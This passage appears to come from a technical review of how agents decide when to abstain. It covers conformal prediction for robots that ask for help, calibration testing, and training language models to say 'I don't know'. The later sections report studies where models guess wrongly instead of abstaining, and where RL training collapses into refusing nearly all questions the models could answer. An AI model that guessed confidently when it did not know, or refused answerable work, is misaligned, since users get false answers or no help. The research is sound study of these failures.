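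The model therefore still ranks the best action first. In each round, the regret due to model error is at most some multiple of ρ times that round's regret, so the harm it can do shrinks as the regret shrinks. If model error accounts for at most half of the regret, the total is at most twice what ordinary statistical error would cause, and the average regret per round still goes to zero.

For a standard linear algorithm, the proof requires ρ to shrink as 1/(d√log T). In *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) prove regret of order √T for a different algorithm with ρ of order 1/√d, however long the run is. With 100 times as many features, the permitted ρ falls 10-fold instead of 100-fold. The algorithm works in batches, and after each batch it drops the actions that look clearly worse than the best remaining one.

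An agent can't check this condition in advance, because the shortfalls depend on the reward of the best action, which the agent is still trying to find. The condition is a less strict structural assumption, but it may still be false.

### Stopping when plausible policies disagree

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study an agent that imitates an expert in one environment and then has to act in another, where the same actions may have different effects. The agent has recordings of what the expert saw and did in the first environment, but only of what the expert saw in the second. For instance, a self-driving car might learn from fully instrumented cars in one city and have only dashcam footage from the next.

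In its simplest form, their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows:

1. It keeps every policy that matches all of the expert's actions in the training data.
2. It selects one of these policies to act.
3. It uses the recordings from the new environment to select a small set of other surviving policies, called validators.
4. The agent follows the acting policy until any validator would do something different, and then stops.

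This stopping rule is abstention, and Goel and colleagues use the two words interchangeably. It is a confidence gate based on disagreement within a version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with the data. When the gate blocks an action, the agent stops or hands control to the expert.

A few validators are enough, by a symmetry argument. If 19 validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution, the challenger has at most a 1 in 20 chance of disagreeing with the acting policy before any validator does. A result from game theory shows that validators can be drawn so that this bound holds on the recorded runs for every surviving policy, including the expert's own.

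If no policy in the class matches the expert exactly, the algorithm allows some mismatch with the training data but penalises it. Let Δ be the smallest chance, for any policy in the class, of departing from the expert at some point during a run, taking whichever environment is worse. With K validators, a penalty also set to K and unlimited data, two quantities are each at most

(K + 1)Δ + 1/K

on average. One is the chance of stopping needlessly in the training environment. The other is the extra cost before stopping in the new environment, as a share of the largest possible cost of a run. More validators catch more errors but also cause more needless stops. For Δ = 0.01, K = 10 gives a limit of 0.21. For Δ = 0.0001, K = 100 gives 0.02.

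The guarantee therefore weakens gradually, but in proportion to √Δ rather than Δ. Even a class of policies that departs from the expert in only 1% of runs can have an extra loss of up to 21% of the maximum.

Limiting the loss before the agent stops isn't enough if it stops just after the situation has become unrecoverable. For stochastic policies, Goel and colleagues also bound the loss over the whole run when an expert takes over after the agent stops. That proof requires the expert's policy to be in the policy class.

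One experiment tested a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander. The training environment had no wind, while the new one had wind and a stronger initial push. Each of the 20 trials used 30 training runs, 30 recordings from the windy environment and three validators. With a suitable threshold, the agent rarely handed over control in calm conditions but reliably did so in wind. As the threshold increased, handovers became rarer and the costs in wind rose towards those of the unaided learner. The experiment used a heuristic to choose the validators, so it doesn't directly test the theorem.

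### What a test cannot detect

RLB tries only d + 1 actions before deciding. If one of 1,000 actions deviates from the linear model and RLB tries 21, it has about a 2% chance of trying the one that deviates. Ghosh and colleagues therefore guarantee good results only when deviations are widespread. Testing all 1,000 actions would give up the linear model's main advantage.

Abstaining can also keep an agent from getting the evidence it needs to test its assumptions. The robot that stayed at the depot would have corrected its model by taking the job, but nothing it saw at the depot could show it was too cautious. A KWIK learner has the opposite problem, because it never finds out when its confident predictions are wrong.

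Another limitation of Pacchiano and colleagues' test is that it can eliminate a learner only after the learner has earned too little reward. That is acceptable when the failures are late parcels, but if the first failure is a catastrophe, the test can't eliminate the learner until the harm is done. A perfect record is also weak evidence about rare failures. With 95% confidence, 1,000 safe crossings rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 safe crossings.

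### Finding errors without a failure

A mentor can reveal a false assumption before it does any harm, because the agent can compare the mentor's answer with its own before acting. For this to work, the agent has to ask even when it is confident, for example through random audits. In the bar puzzle, the learner was certain that nothing would happen when B came alone, but it was wrong every Tuesday. If it asked the mentor on a random 5% of the nights when it was confident, it would discover the error after 20 Tuesdays on average, with about a 7% chance of still not knowing after a year.

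Random audits are much less useful against a first catastrophe, since auditing 5% of cases misses the first dangerous one 95% of the time. Also asking for help in unfamiliar situations, as Plaut and colleagues' agent does, can catch the first dangerous case, but only if the agent's measure of distance reflects how that case differs from familiar ones.

Simulators let an agent fail without harm, so a test can collect as many failures as it needs. But a simulator doesn't repair a model that is too simple. Lattimore and colleagues analyse an agent with a perfect simulator, which can try any action in any state. If a linear model predicts the value of every policy to within ε, their method finds a policy whose shortfall is of order

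ε√d / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the agent in effect plans about 10 steps ahead, and rewards of at most 1 per step add up to at most 10. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the possible shortfall is then about 3.2, ignoring constants. Lattimore and colleagues believe that the factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is unavoidable.

The simulator may also be wrong about the world. SeqRejectron can provide a partial check, because its training environment can be a simulation while its recordings come from real roads. Its guarantee takes the same form even if the dashcam footage comes from different drivers than the one operating the simulated car, although Δ then also includes the differences between the drivers. The check still depends on people having already driven safely through the conditions the agent will meet.

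## How is the calibration of an agent's confidence intervals checked?

A tester can find out whether 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time only by knowing the true value, so most checks use a simulator. To test a delivery robot's intervals for its chance of slipping on a ramp, for example, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Set the true chance of slipping in the simulator, say to 4%.
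2. Let the robot collect data in its usual way and calculate its interval.
3. Record whether the interval contains 4%, and how wide it is.
4. Start again from nothing with new random numbers, many times over, and report the share of intervals that contained 4%.

In step 2, the robot decides for itself when to cross. If it gives up on any ramp where the first crossing goes badly, it never collects the good results that would correct its estimate. A test with 100 prearranged crossings per ramp would miss this problem.

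The measured coverage has a margin of error too. With n independent runs and a true coverage of c, the 95% margin is about 1.96√(c(1 − c)/n). For c = 0.95, this gives:

| Independent runs | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±8.5 |
| 50 | ±6.0 |
| 500 | ±1.9 |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 |

*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reviewed published simulations and found that 500 and 1,000 runs were common choices. Only four of the 87 studies that reported the number of runs gave any reason for it.

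Coverage is also an average over possible datasets, so a system built from a single dataset may have higher or lower coverage. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a system that raises an alarm when a robot's state resembles past states that people marked as unsafe. To check a guarantee of 90% coverage, the researchers built the system 1,000 times, each from a new set of 30 unsafe examples, and tested each version on 1,000 others. Average coverage was between 90% and 96.5%, as the theory predicts, but individual systems scored above or below that range. With 60 or 120 examples, the results clustered more tightly around 90%.

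### Calibration curves and recalibration

A robot that predicts a continuous quantity, such as the duration of a trip, can report a whole probability distribution. A calibration curve tests all of it at once. For each probability p, the tester counts how often the outcome fell below the value that the robot expected it to stay under with probability p. Suppose 1,000 test trips give these results:

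| Predicted share of trips below the value | Observed share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 78% |

A calibrated robot's points would lie on a diagonal line. This robot is overconfident, because the range between its 10% and 90% values should contain 80% of trips but contains only 56%.

Recalibration uses the curve to correct the model's predictions. The developer fits a function R that maps each predicted probability to the observed one, so that R(0.9) = 0.78, and applies R to all later predictions. To find a duration that 90% of trips will stay under, the robot looks for the p at which R(p) = 0.9, which might be 0.97. The trips used to fit R must be separate from those used to train the model, and a fair test of the recalibrated model needs a third set.

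Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added this step to agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it. They first tested it on bandit problems with LinUCB, a linear algorithm similar to OFUL. The table gives total reward over 2,000 rounds, averaged over ten trials.

| Data | LinUCB | With recalibration | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
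| Synthetic, truly linear | 1,209.8 | 1,210.3 | 1,231.8 |
| Mushroom | 1,429.4 | 1,676.1 | 3,122.0 |
| Covertype | 558.1 | 677.8 | 1,200.0 |
| Adult | 131.3 | 198.9 | 1,200.0 |
| Census | 207.6 | 603.7 | 1,200.0 |

Recalibration made no difference where the linear assumption was true. It helped where the assumption could fail, although the gain on the mushroom data is uncertain because the results varied so much between trials. Recalibration makes a wrong model's intervals better calibrated without correcting the model itself, and on the four real datasets the recalibrated agent still earned only 17% to 56% of the best possible reward.

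In another test, an agent ordered perishable goods using sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Without recalibration it ordered too little, and unmet demand was 5.4% of the units shipped. Recalibration cut this to 2.8%, while waste rose from 1.0% to 2.2%. Malik and colleagues report an overall improvement of 14%, but their combined total for waste and unmet demand fell from 20,506 units to 16,793, a drop of 18%. A simple rule that always stocked 1.5 times the expected demand did worse than the agent with or without recalibration, with a total of 25,516 units.

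Malik and colleagues also recalibrated a leading agent that controlled simulated robots by planning with an ensemble of neural networks. The recalibrated version did at least as well as the original on all three tasks. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it needed about half as much experience as the previous best method.

They warn that recalibration can produce intervals that are calibrated but too wide to be useful. Suppose the robot's intervals are calibrated on tarmac but far too narrow on cobbles. A single correction for both widens the tarmac intervals needlessly and leaves the cobble intervals too narrow, even though the average coverage is right. A coverage figure therefore means little without the interval widths.

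### Predictions many steps ahead

Theorists often assume calibration. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) proves its safety results for a calibrated model and calls this assumption very common. It adds that developers can recalibrate a neural network's one-step-ahead predictions.

Planning requires predictions many steps ahead, and small errors compound. *HopCast* (2025) therefore calibrates multi-step predictions and compares the result with ensembles like those Malik and colleagues used. It argues that a planner with a miscalibrated model will choose plans that are too optimistic or too cautious.

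An agent's confidence intervals can be severely miscalibrated. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested four models of a robot's movements. If a model's errors follow a normal distribution, 68% of outcomes should fall within one predicted standard deviation. The share was far lower for all four models, and it fell further as they predicted further ahead. The average error was between ten and ten thousand times the predicted standard deviation. The planning method under test discards the predicted standard deviation, so the miscalibration may not have harmed it, but a confidence gate that relied on that output would almost never have stopped the robot.

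Malik and colleagues note that a badly scaled model can still be useful if it ranks actions correctly. Correct ranking is enough for a planner that only compares actions with each other, but a gate compares an estimate with a fixed threshold, so the estimate must also have the right scale.

### Judging a new policy from an old policy's data

Before replacing a policy, a developer may use off-policy evaluation to get a confidence interval for the new policy's performance from data that only the old one collected. The usual method gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If the old policy took the north route half the time and the new one would take it 90% of the time, each north choice gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weights multiply along a run, so 20 such choices in a row give a weight of about 127,000, and a few runs can dominate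 the estimate.

Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, reduce this problem with simulated runs. Their DR-PPI method averages the new policy's simulated returns, then adds a correction:

estimate = average simulated return + average of (weighted real return − simulated return from the same start).

If the simulator overstates returns by 100, the correction should average about −100. A companion method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for one particular starting state. Mandyam and colleagues tested both on 95% intervals in four settings:

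| Setting | Runs | DR-PPI coverage | DR-PPI average width | CP-Gen coverage | CP-Gen average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | 50 | 96% | 1,951 | 98% | 5,577 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 50 | 96% | 1.17 | 92% | 1.44 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 96% | 292 | 92% | 65 |
| Hospital records (potassium doses) | 50 | 98% | 1.16 | 94% | 0.21 |

Mandyam and colleagues attribute the figures below 95% to an approximation in CP-Gen's weights, but with so few runs, chance could also explain them. A result of 46 out of 50 is consistent with true coverage from about 81% to 98%, so the experiment could not have detected a moderate shortfall.

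DR-PPI achieves this coverage with wide intervals. In the inventory problem, the new policy's true value was −429, and one DR-PPI interval ran from −2,106 to −188. A simpler method that pooled real and simulated runs without a correction gave an interval from −808 to −754. That interval was 35 times narrower but missed the true value by more than 300.

Mandyam and colleagues suggest choosing between DR-PPI and ordinary weighting by taking whichever interval is narrower. But an interval can be narrow because its data happened to vary too little, so this rule could lower coverage and needs its own coverage test.

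### Robots that ask for help

Split conformal prediction sets an interval's width, or the size of a set of possible answers, from the model's errors on held-out data. It needs no assumption about how good the underlying model is. Ren, Dixit and colleagues used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) to decide when a robot should consult a person.

A language model lists possible next steps for the robot and gives each a confidence. Asked to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, for instance, the robot should ask which bowl is meant. The developer sets the threshold as follows:

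1. Collect N example tasks with known right answers. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. For each, calculate a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the permitted failure rate. For ε = 0.15 this is the 341st smallest.
4. If that score is 0.80, keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.20 in future tasks.

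The robot acts if only one option is left and otherwise asks. For example, it asks when the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, but uses the plastic bowl when the scores are 0.75 and 0.15.

The guarantee requires the 400 examples and the new task to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 401 tasks is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this condition. The new task's score is then equally likely to hold any of the 401 positions in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is in the first 341 is at least 341/401, or about 85%. When it is, the right answer is among the options kept.

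The 85% is again an average over possible sets of examples. To be 99% sure that their own set would give at least 85% coverage, Ren and colleagues aimed higher, at about 89% for 400 examples.

A weak model makes the robot ask for help more often but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. In one kitchen test, GPT-3.5 was biased towards answers labelled D and E. It still met the 85% target for planning, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with a better model.

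When a task has several steps, each step changes what the robot sees next, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each whole task as one example and score it by the model's lowest confidence in a right answer at any step. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted food according to a person's partly stated preferences. It succeeded 74% of the time, against a target of 75%. Without help, it succeeded 38% of the time.

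But the arm asked for help in 92% of these trials, so it worked alone in only four. It failed in 13 trials, which could have included all four unaided ones without changing the overall result. The guarantee covers all tasks together, including those a person effectively solved, and sets no separate limit on errors when the robot acts alone. It also assumes that the person answers correctly.

The warning system from *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback* applies the same ranking argument to failures only, to limit the share of unsafe runs that occur without an alarm. A limit of ε requires at least 1/ε − 1 recorded failures, so a 1% miss rate requires at least 99. Collecting that many is practical for a small drone in a padded room, but less so for a robot whose failures could cause serious damage.

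### When conditions change after calibration

The ranking argument fails if new tasks differ from the calibration examples. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues measured the effect in *When Environments Shift* (2026), using a simulated vehicle that shares a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The vehicle predicts where the obstacles will go and draws a region around each prediction. These regions should contain the obstacles' true positions 90% of the time. The vehicle then plans a path around the regions.

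The researchers built ten test environments in which the obstacles' paths differed progressively more from those in the calibration data. With fixed calibration data, the vehicle often collided when it planned only at the start. It had fewer collisions when it replanned at every step, even where coverage had worsened, because it could correct its course in time when the intervals were wrong.

Their own method measures how fast the obstacles move sideways and generates artificial calibration data to match. It also widens the regions to allow for errors in those data. With both steps, the vehicle met the 90% target in all ten environments and almost never collided. With the artificial data alone, it still collided when it planned only once.

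Instead of exchangeability, this method assumes that sideways speed captures the relevant change and that the developer can limit the remaining error. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of a shift without some prior knowledge. They trained their data generator on every second environment, so most of the "unseen" environments lay between two training environments.

Some distribution shifts do little damage. *CoFineLLM* (2025) calibrated a language-model planner for 95% coverage and then gave it missions from a different distribution. Coverage held, and the planner asked for help about 49% less than a comparison method. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic, reports reasonable performance under a severe shift but states that its guarantee no longer applies. These results are reassuring about the shifts tested, but another shift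 of the same size could affect just the cases the model finds hard. Online conformal correction, as in SAFE-BOCP, can adjust to a shift, but only after errors have occurred.

### A simulator with the same blind spot

The easiest way to get a misleadingly good result is to test an agent in a simulator where the assumption in doubt is true. The door robot, for example, pools data from all doors, which assumes that they all jam at the same rate. If every simulated door jams 35% of the time, the robot's interval after 18,500 doors contains the true rate in more than 99% of runs. That result does not show how badly the intervals fail when wooden and metal doors jam at different rates.

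Testing calibration in a simulator can miss errors when a method narrows its intervals by assuming a structure that the simulator shares. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a message gets through from a given position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, with known weights v₁ and v₂ and unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. Data from one position therefore help narrow the intervals at all the others. The coverage proof assumes that this formula is correct. If dust also blocked messages in some valleys, the shared data could make the intervals there narrow and wrong, and tests in a simulator built from the formula would not reveal the error.

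Malik and colleagues' bandit tests show the benefit of including data that doesn't fit the agent's model, because recalibration would have looked pointless on synthetic linear data alone.

### Averages over the wrong cases

Good average coverage can hide complete failure in a small group. If 2% of doors are glass and the robot's intervals never cover the true rate for those doors, 96.9% coverage on the rest still brings the average up to 95%. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that overall calibration does not guarantee calibration in rare, safety-critical groups. Measuring each group separately would reveal the problem, but a random sample of 500 doors would include only about ten glass ones, so the tester has to add more on purpose.

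The tester also has to know which groups to look for. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) trains a classifier to infer which group a case belongs to and adjusts the threshold accordingly. In a test on detecting false statements by language models, both this method and the standard one came close to their target on average, but the standard method's results varied more as the mix of groups changed.

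A gate selects the cases in which the agent acts, and intervals that are calibrated overall can be wrong much more often in those cases. Suppose a robot assesses 1,000 ramps, of which 40 are safe enough to cross and 960 fall just short. Its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, and 2.5% of them lie entirely above it. The robot crosses a ramp only if the whole interval is above the safety threshold. It crosses the 40 safe ramps, but also about 24 of the others, because their intervals are too high. About 38% of the ramps it crosses are therefore below the threshold.

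The relevant check therefore covers the cases that pass the gate. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a simulated cart that balances a pole. For five successive versions of the agent's model, the researchers tried 32 random actions in each state of a grid and compared the model's predictions with what happened. Every version was accurate throughout the region its gate accepted. Each was also accurate in a much larger region, so the gate was more cautious than necessary. On a real robot, a tester could measure errors inside the accepted region but would learn little about needless caution, because the robot doesn't act outside that region.

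An interval can also be correct about a quantity that has little to do with danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared warning signals for a moving robot. Uncertainty about the robot's next state was high in open space, while signals from its distance sensor rose near obstacles. No general theorem guarantees that a model is uncertain where a collision is likely. *Towards Safe World Models* suggests comparing an agent's uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar states with its uncertainty just before a safety violation.

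### Peeking and double counting

Testers often look at results as they arrive and stop when they have seen enough. If a tester looks ten times, evenly spaced, an ordinary test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has about a 19% chance of raising at least one. Stopping as soon as coverage looks good has the opposite effect, making the test more likely to miss poor calibration.

One remedy is a statistic that a tester may check after every run. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide when to interrupt a software agent. It works like a bet that something is wrong. To audit 95% intervals this way, a tester could start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 2.73 each time an interval misses and by 0.91 each time one doesn't. If at most 5% of intervals miss, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the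 tester looks. If 20% miss, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 25 runs.

Chen and colleagues learn rules for spotting trouble, such as an agent repeating an action and getting an error. On a set of programming tasks, a small language model processed 34% less text with this method, but the method also interrupted 14% of the runs that needed no intervention. Their guarantee holds only if future runs are exchangeable with past runs of the same type.

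Counting correlated steps as independent makes a test look more precise than it is. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* used four independent trajectories of 400 steps each for one of its tests. That is 1,600 predictions, but neighbouring steps share the same speed, floor and early mistakes. If any two steps in the same trajectory have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent observations is

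1,600 / (1 + 399ρ).

With ρ = 0.1 this is about 39, and the margin of error on 95% coverage rises from about ±1 point to ±7. The researchers found that one apparent result, that a model's uncertainty was no better than chance over short horizons, came from having only four trajectories. Scoring each run once, as Ren and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

### Breaking the assumption on purpose

A single test can't show whether an agent degrades gracefully. For that, a tester has to make the assumption gradually more false:

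1. Choose a number that measures the violation, such as the difference in jam rate between two kinds of door or the share of doors made of glass.
2. Fix the agent's settings and its gate before looking at any results.
3. Start with no violation and increase it in steps, past the largest value that seems plausible.
4. At each step, use several hundred independent runs to measure coverage, the abstention rate and the failure rate, with separate figures for each kind of situation.
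5. Plot all three against the size of the violation.

The coverage, abstention and failure curves need to be on the same plot because each is ambiguous alone. Falling coverage is tolerable if the agent abstains more and failures stay rare. A low failure rate is unimpressive if the agent has stopped acting. The dangerous pattern is coverage that falls while abstention stays flat.

The door robot shows this pattern. It pushes a door only if its whole interval for the jam rate is below 0.37. The figures below are for a robot that has observed 18,500 doors, half wooden and half metal.

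| True jam rate, wood / metal | Intervals that contain a door's own rate | Calls to the operator | Jams per push | Pushes that should have been calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.35 | Over 99% | About 0 | 35% | 0 |
| 0.345 / 0.355 | 92% | About 0 | 35% | 0 |
| 0.34 / 0.36 | 50% | About 0 | 35% | 0 |
| 0.32 / 0.38 | About 0 | About 0 | 35% | 50% |
| 0.30 / 0.40 | About 0 | About 0 | 35% | 50% |

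The coverage of the robot's confidence intervals drops sharply before the robot makes its first wrong decision, so the drop works as an early warning. The overall failure rate stays the same because the robot jams more often at metal doors and less often at wooden ones. Only a separate failure rate for metal doors would show the harm.

Mandyam and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind for coverage alone. Their methods need to know how often the old policy took each action, and in the inventory problem it took each of 11 actions 9.1% of the time. The researchers raised the assumed probability of five actions and lowered that of five others:

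| Error in each probability, in percentage points | DR-PPI coverage | CP-Gen coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 92% |
| 1 | 90% | 84% |
| 2 | 82% | 84% |
| 3 | 72% | 80% |

With 50 runs per figure, chance could explain the small early drops but not the fall to 72%. The decline is gradual, and Mandyam and colleagues consider the error in the last row very large. A developer who has to estimate the old policy from records could use such a table to decide how accurate the estimate must be. Rahaman and colleagues plotted coverage and safety together across their ten environments, so they could see that replanning prevented collisions even as coverage fell.

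### How many trials a rare disaster takes

Calibration tests work best for common events. If a disaster has never happened in testing, a tester can only put an upper bound on its probability. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so with 95% confidence the rate is below about 3/n. Drug-safety researchers know this as the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that did not appear in a trial.

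The drone had no collisions in 50 test flights with the warning system, but crashed in 52% of flights without it. Fifty flights without a collision only show that the collision rate is below about 6%. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, those trials would take one robot 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months of continuous driving. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

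The trials must also be able to reveal the failure. When a drug is reported to have had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. A robot that abstained at every wet ramp never failed on one, but those trials are no evidence that it can cross a wet ramp.

A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, but the resulting limit applies only to the simulator and the mixture of conditions tested. If 2% of the ramps were steel, 600 of the trials were on steel, and the limit for steel is 1 in 200.

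## Do language models learn to abstain when trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", but most training gives it no reason to. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a common way to train models on problems whose answers a program can check, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A blind guess at a four-option question therefore earns 0.25 on average, while abstaining earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such training and grading teach models to guess when they are uncertain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that, when asked for Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong.

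Some ignorance is unavoidable. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers show that even error-free training text leads to errors about facts that lack repeated support in it, such as one person's birthday. But a model can abstain when it doesn't know a date. Under the three-valued reward with λ = 1, the blind guess earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, so abstaining becomes the better choice.

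The habit of always answering may also spread beyond the questions used in training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) reviews a study in which training on school arithmetic, which involved no tools, made agents more likely to call tools that were unavailable. In another study, training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, though that figure comes from only two pairs of models.

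### Warnings in the prompt

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer does little to make it abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models from 2025 on questions in arithmetic, medicine and science. They told the models that abstaining earned 0 and that a wrong answer carried a penalty, which they varied from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and made errors on more than 10% of questions. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers 10% of questions wrong averages about −9 per question.

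*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that applying the threshold rule to models' own stated confidence would often have improved their scores, but that instructing the models to use that confidence themselves changed almost nothing.

Newer models do much better at a low penalty. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions with λ = 1 and multiplies the average score by 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that the best models scored only slightly above 0. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67, even though the company has removed the questions that had become too easy.

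Fable answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a score of 67 means that about 12% of its answers are wrong. It therefore gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. The same answers would score worse than abstaining on every question at any λ above about 6.6, and would average −1.5 per question at λ = 19. Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters ranks third on this measure, at 8%, so a low rate shows that a model is willing to abstain but is little evidence of how much it knows.

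A fixed penalty can't show whether a model becomes more cautious when the stakes rise. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the required confidence increased. When the required confidence was 0.75 or 0.9, all four still scored below a model that always abstains.

Moon then tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less often. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model's abstentions depend on the stakes.

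Wording also matters for agents. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user who insisted on a claim raised one model's abstention rate by 41 percentage points when the evidence was neutral. A confident earlier message from the assistant lowered another model's rate by 32 points. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), GPT-5.5 inspected 60% of cases when the stated chance of a problem was 10%, and only 74% when it was 70%. The stated severity had a much larger effect, but a sound decision depends on both probability and severity.

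### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, puts the penalty into the training reward instead. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and varied only the size of the penalty, λ. With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With λ = 10, errors fell below 1%.

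With λ = 20, training produced a model that abstained on everything, even though a much better policy existed. The λ = 10 model earned an average reward of at least 0.55 with fewer than 1% errors. Scoring that model at λ = 20 would subtract at most another 0.10 for those errors, leaving about 0.45 (ignoring a small penalty for badly formatted answers), while abstaining on everything earns 0.

Even a small reward for refusing can lead a model to refuse almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.05, so refusing had a higher expected reward than answering only when the chance of being right was below 5%. The model ended up refusing 99.9% of questions, although the same training without the refusal reward produced a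 model that got 49% right.

### Why training collapses into silence

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain this kind of collapse with a simple model. Suppose the model answers a question with probability a = σ(v), where v is an adjustable number and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If q is the chance that its answer would be right, answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average. Training adjusts v in proportion to the gradient, which shows how fast the expected reward changes with v:

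gradient = a(1 − a) × m.

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when a = 0.5 and about 0.001 when a = 0.001, so a model that almost always abstains is about 250 times slower to learn that it should answer than one that answers half the time.

This explains why the model keeps abstaining but not how it started. Che and colleagues show that collapse doesn't occur if every question has its own v. In a real model, however, questions share parameters. Suppose λ = 4.5, and the model would be right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the rest. Answering earns an average of 0.45 on the first half and −1.75 on the second, or −0.65 overall. An adjustment that affects all questions equally therefore pushes the model towards abstaining, even on questions it should answer.

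Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but it may not prevent this, because the gradient of the standard penalty contains the same factor a(1 − a) and so fades along with the reward gradient. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards 0, which would look like progress to a developer watching the curve.

In Che and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions within ten training steps, although it could still solve them. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered from this collapse. The paper's proofs don't cover ordinary transformers, the design behind most language models, so the experiments support the mechanism but not the exact rates in the theory.

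GRPO, a popular training algorithm, can also cancel out the size of the penalty for wrong answers. It samples a group of attempts at each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight attempts is a wrong answer and the rest are abstentions, the wrong answer gets a normalised score of −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty λ is 1 or 100. Che and colleagues prove that a model that rarely answers is in effect trained with λ = 1. With λ set to 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82% confident, but this training pushes it to answer whenever its confidence exceeds 50%.

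The same arithmetic probably contributed to the search agent's collapse, because Zhang and colleagues also used GRPO. If a group contains four wrong answers worth 0 and four refusals worth 0.05, the normalised scores are −1 and +1, just as they would be if a refusal were worth 0.5. A model that has not yet learned to search produces many groups with no right answer, and in those groups a tiny refusal reward encourages refusal as strongly as a larger one would.

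### Rewards that depend on the question

The search agent didn't collapse if Zhang and colleagues first trained it on 5,000 example searches by a stronger model. But a fixed refusal reward still sacrificed many right answers. They therefore measured how often a model without abstention training could answer each question, and set the refusal reward to

1 − p^γ,

where p is that success rate and γ is a "courage" factor. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns 0.13 on a question with p = 0.5 and 0.45 on one with p = 0.05. The break-even point is a success rate of about 25%. The method also lowers the refusal reward when the model refuses more often than expected, and raises it when it refuses less.

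| Training | Right answers | Refusals | Accuracy when answering |
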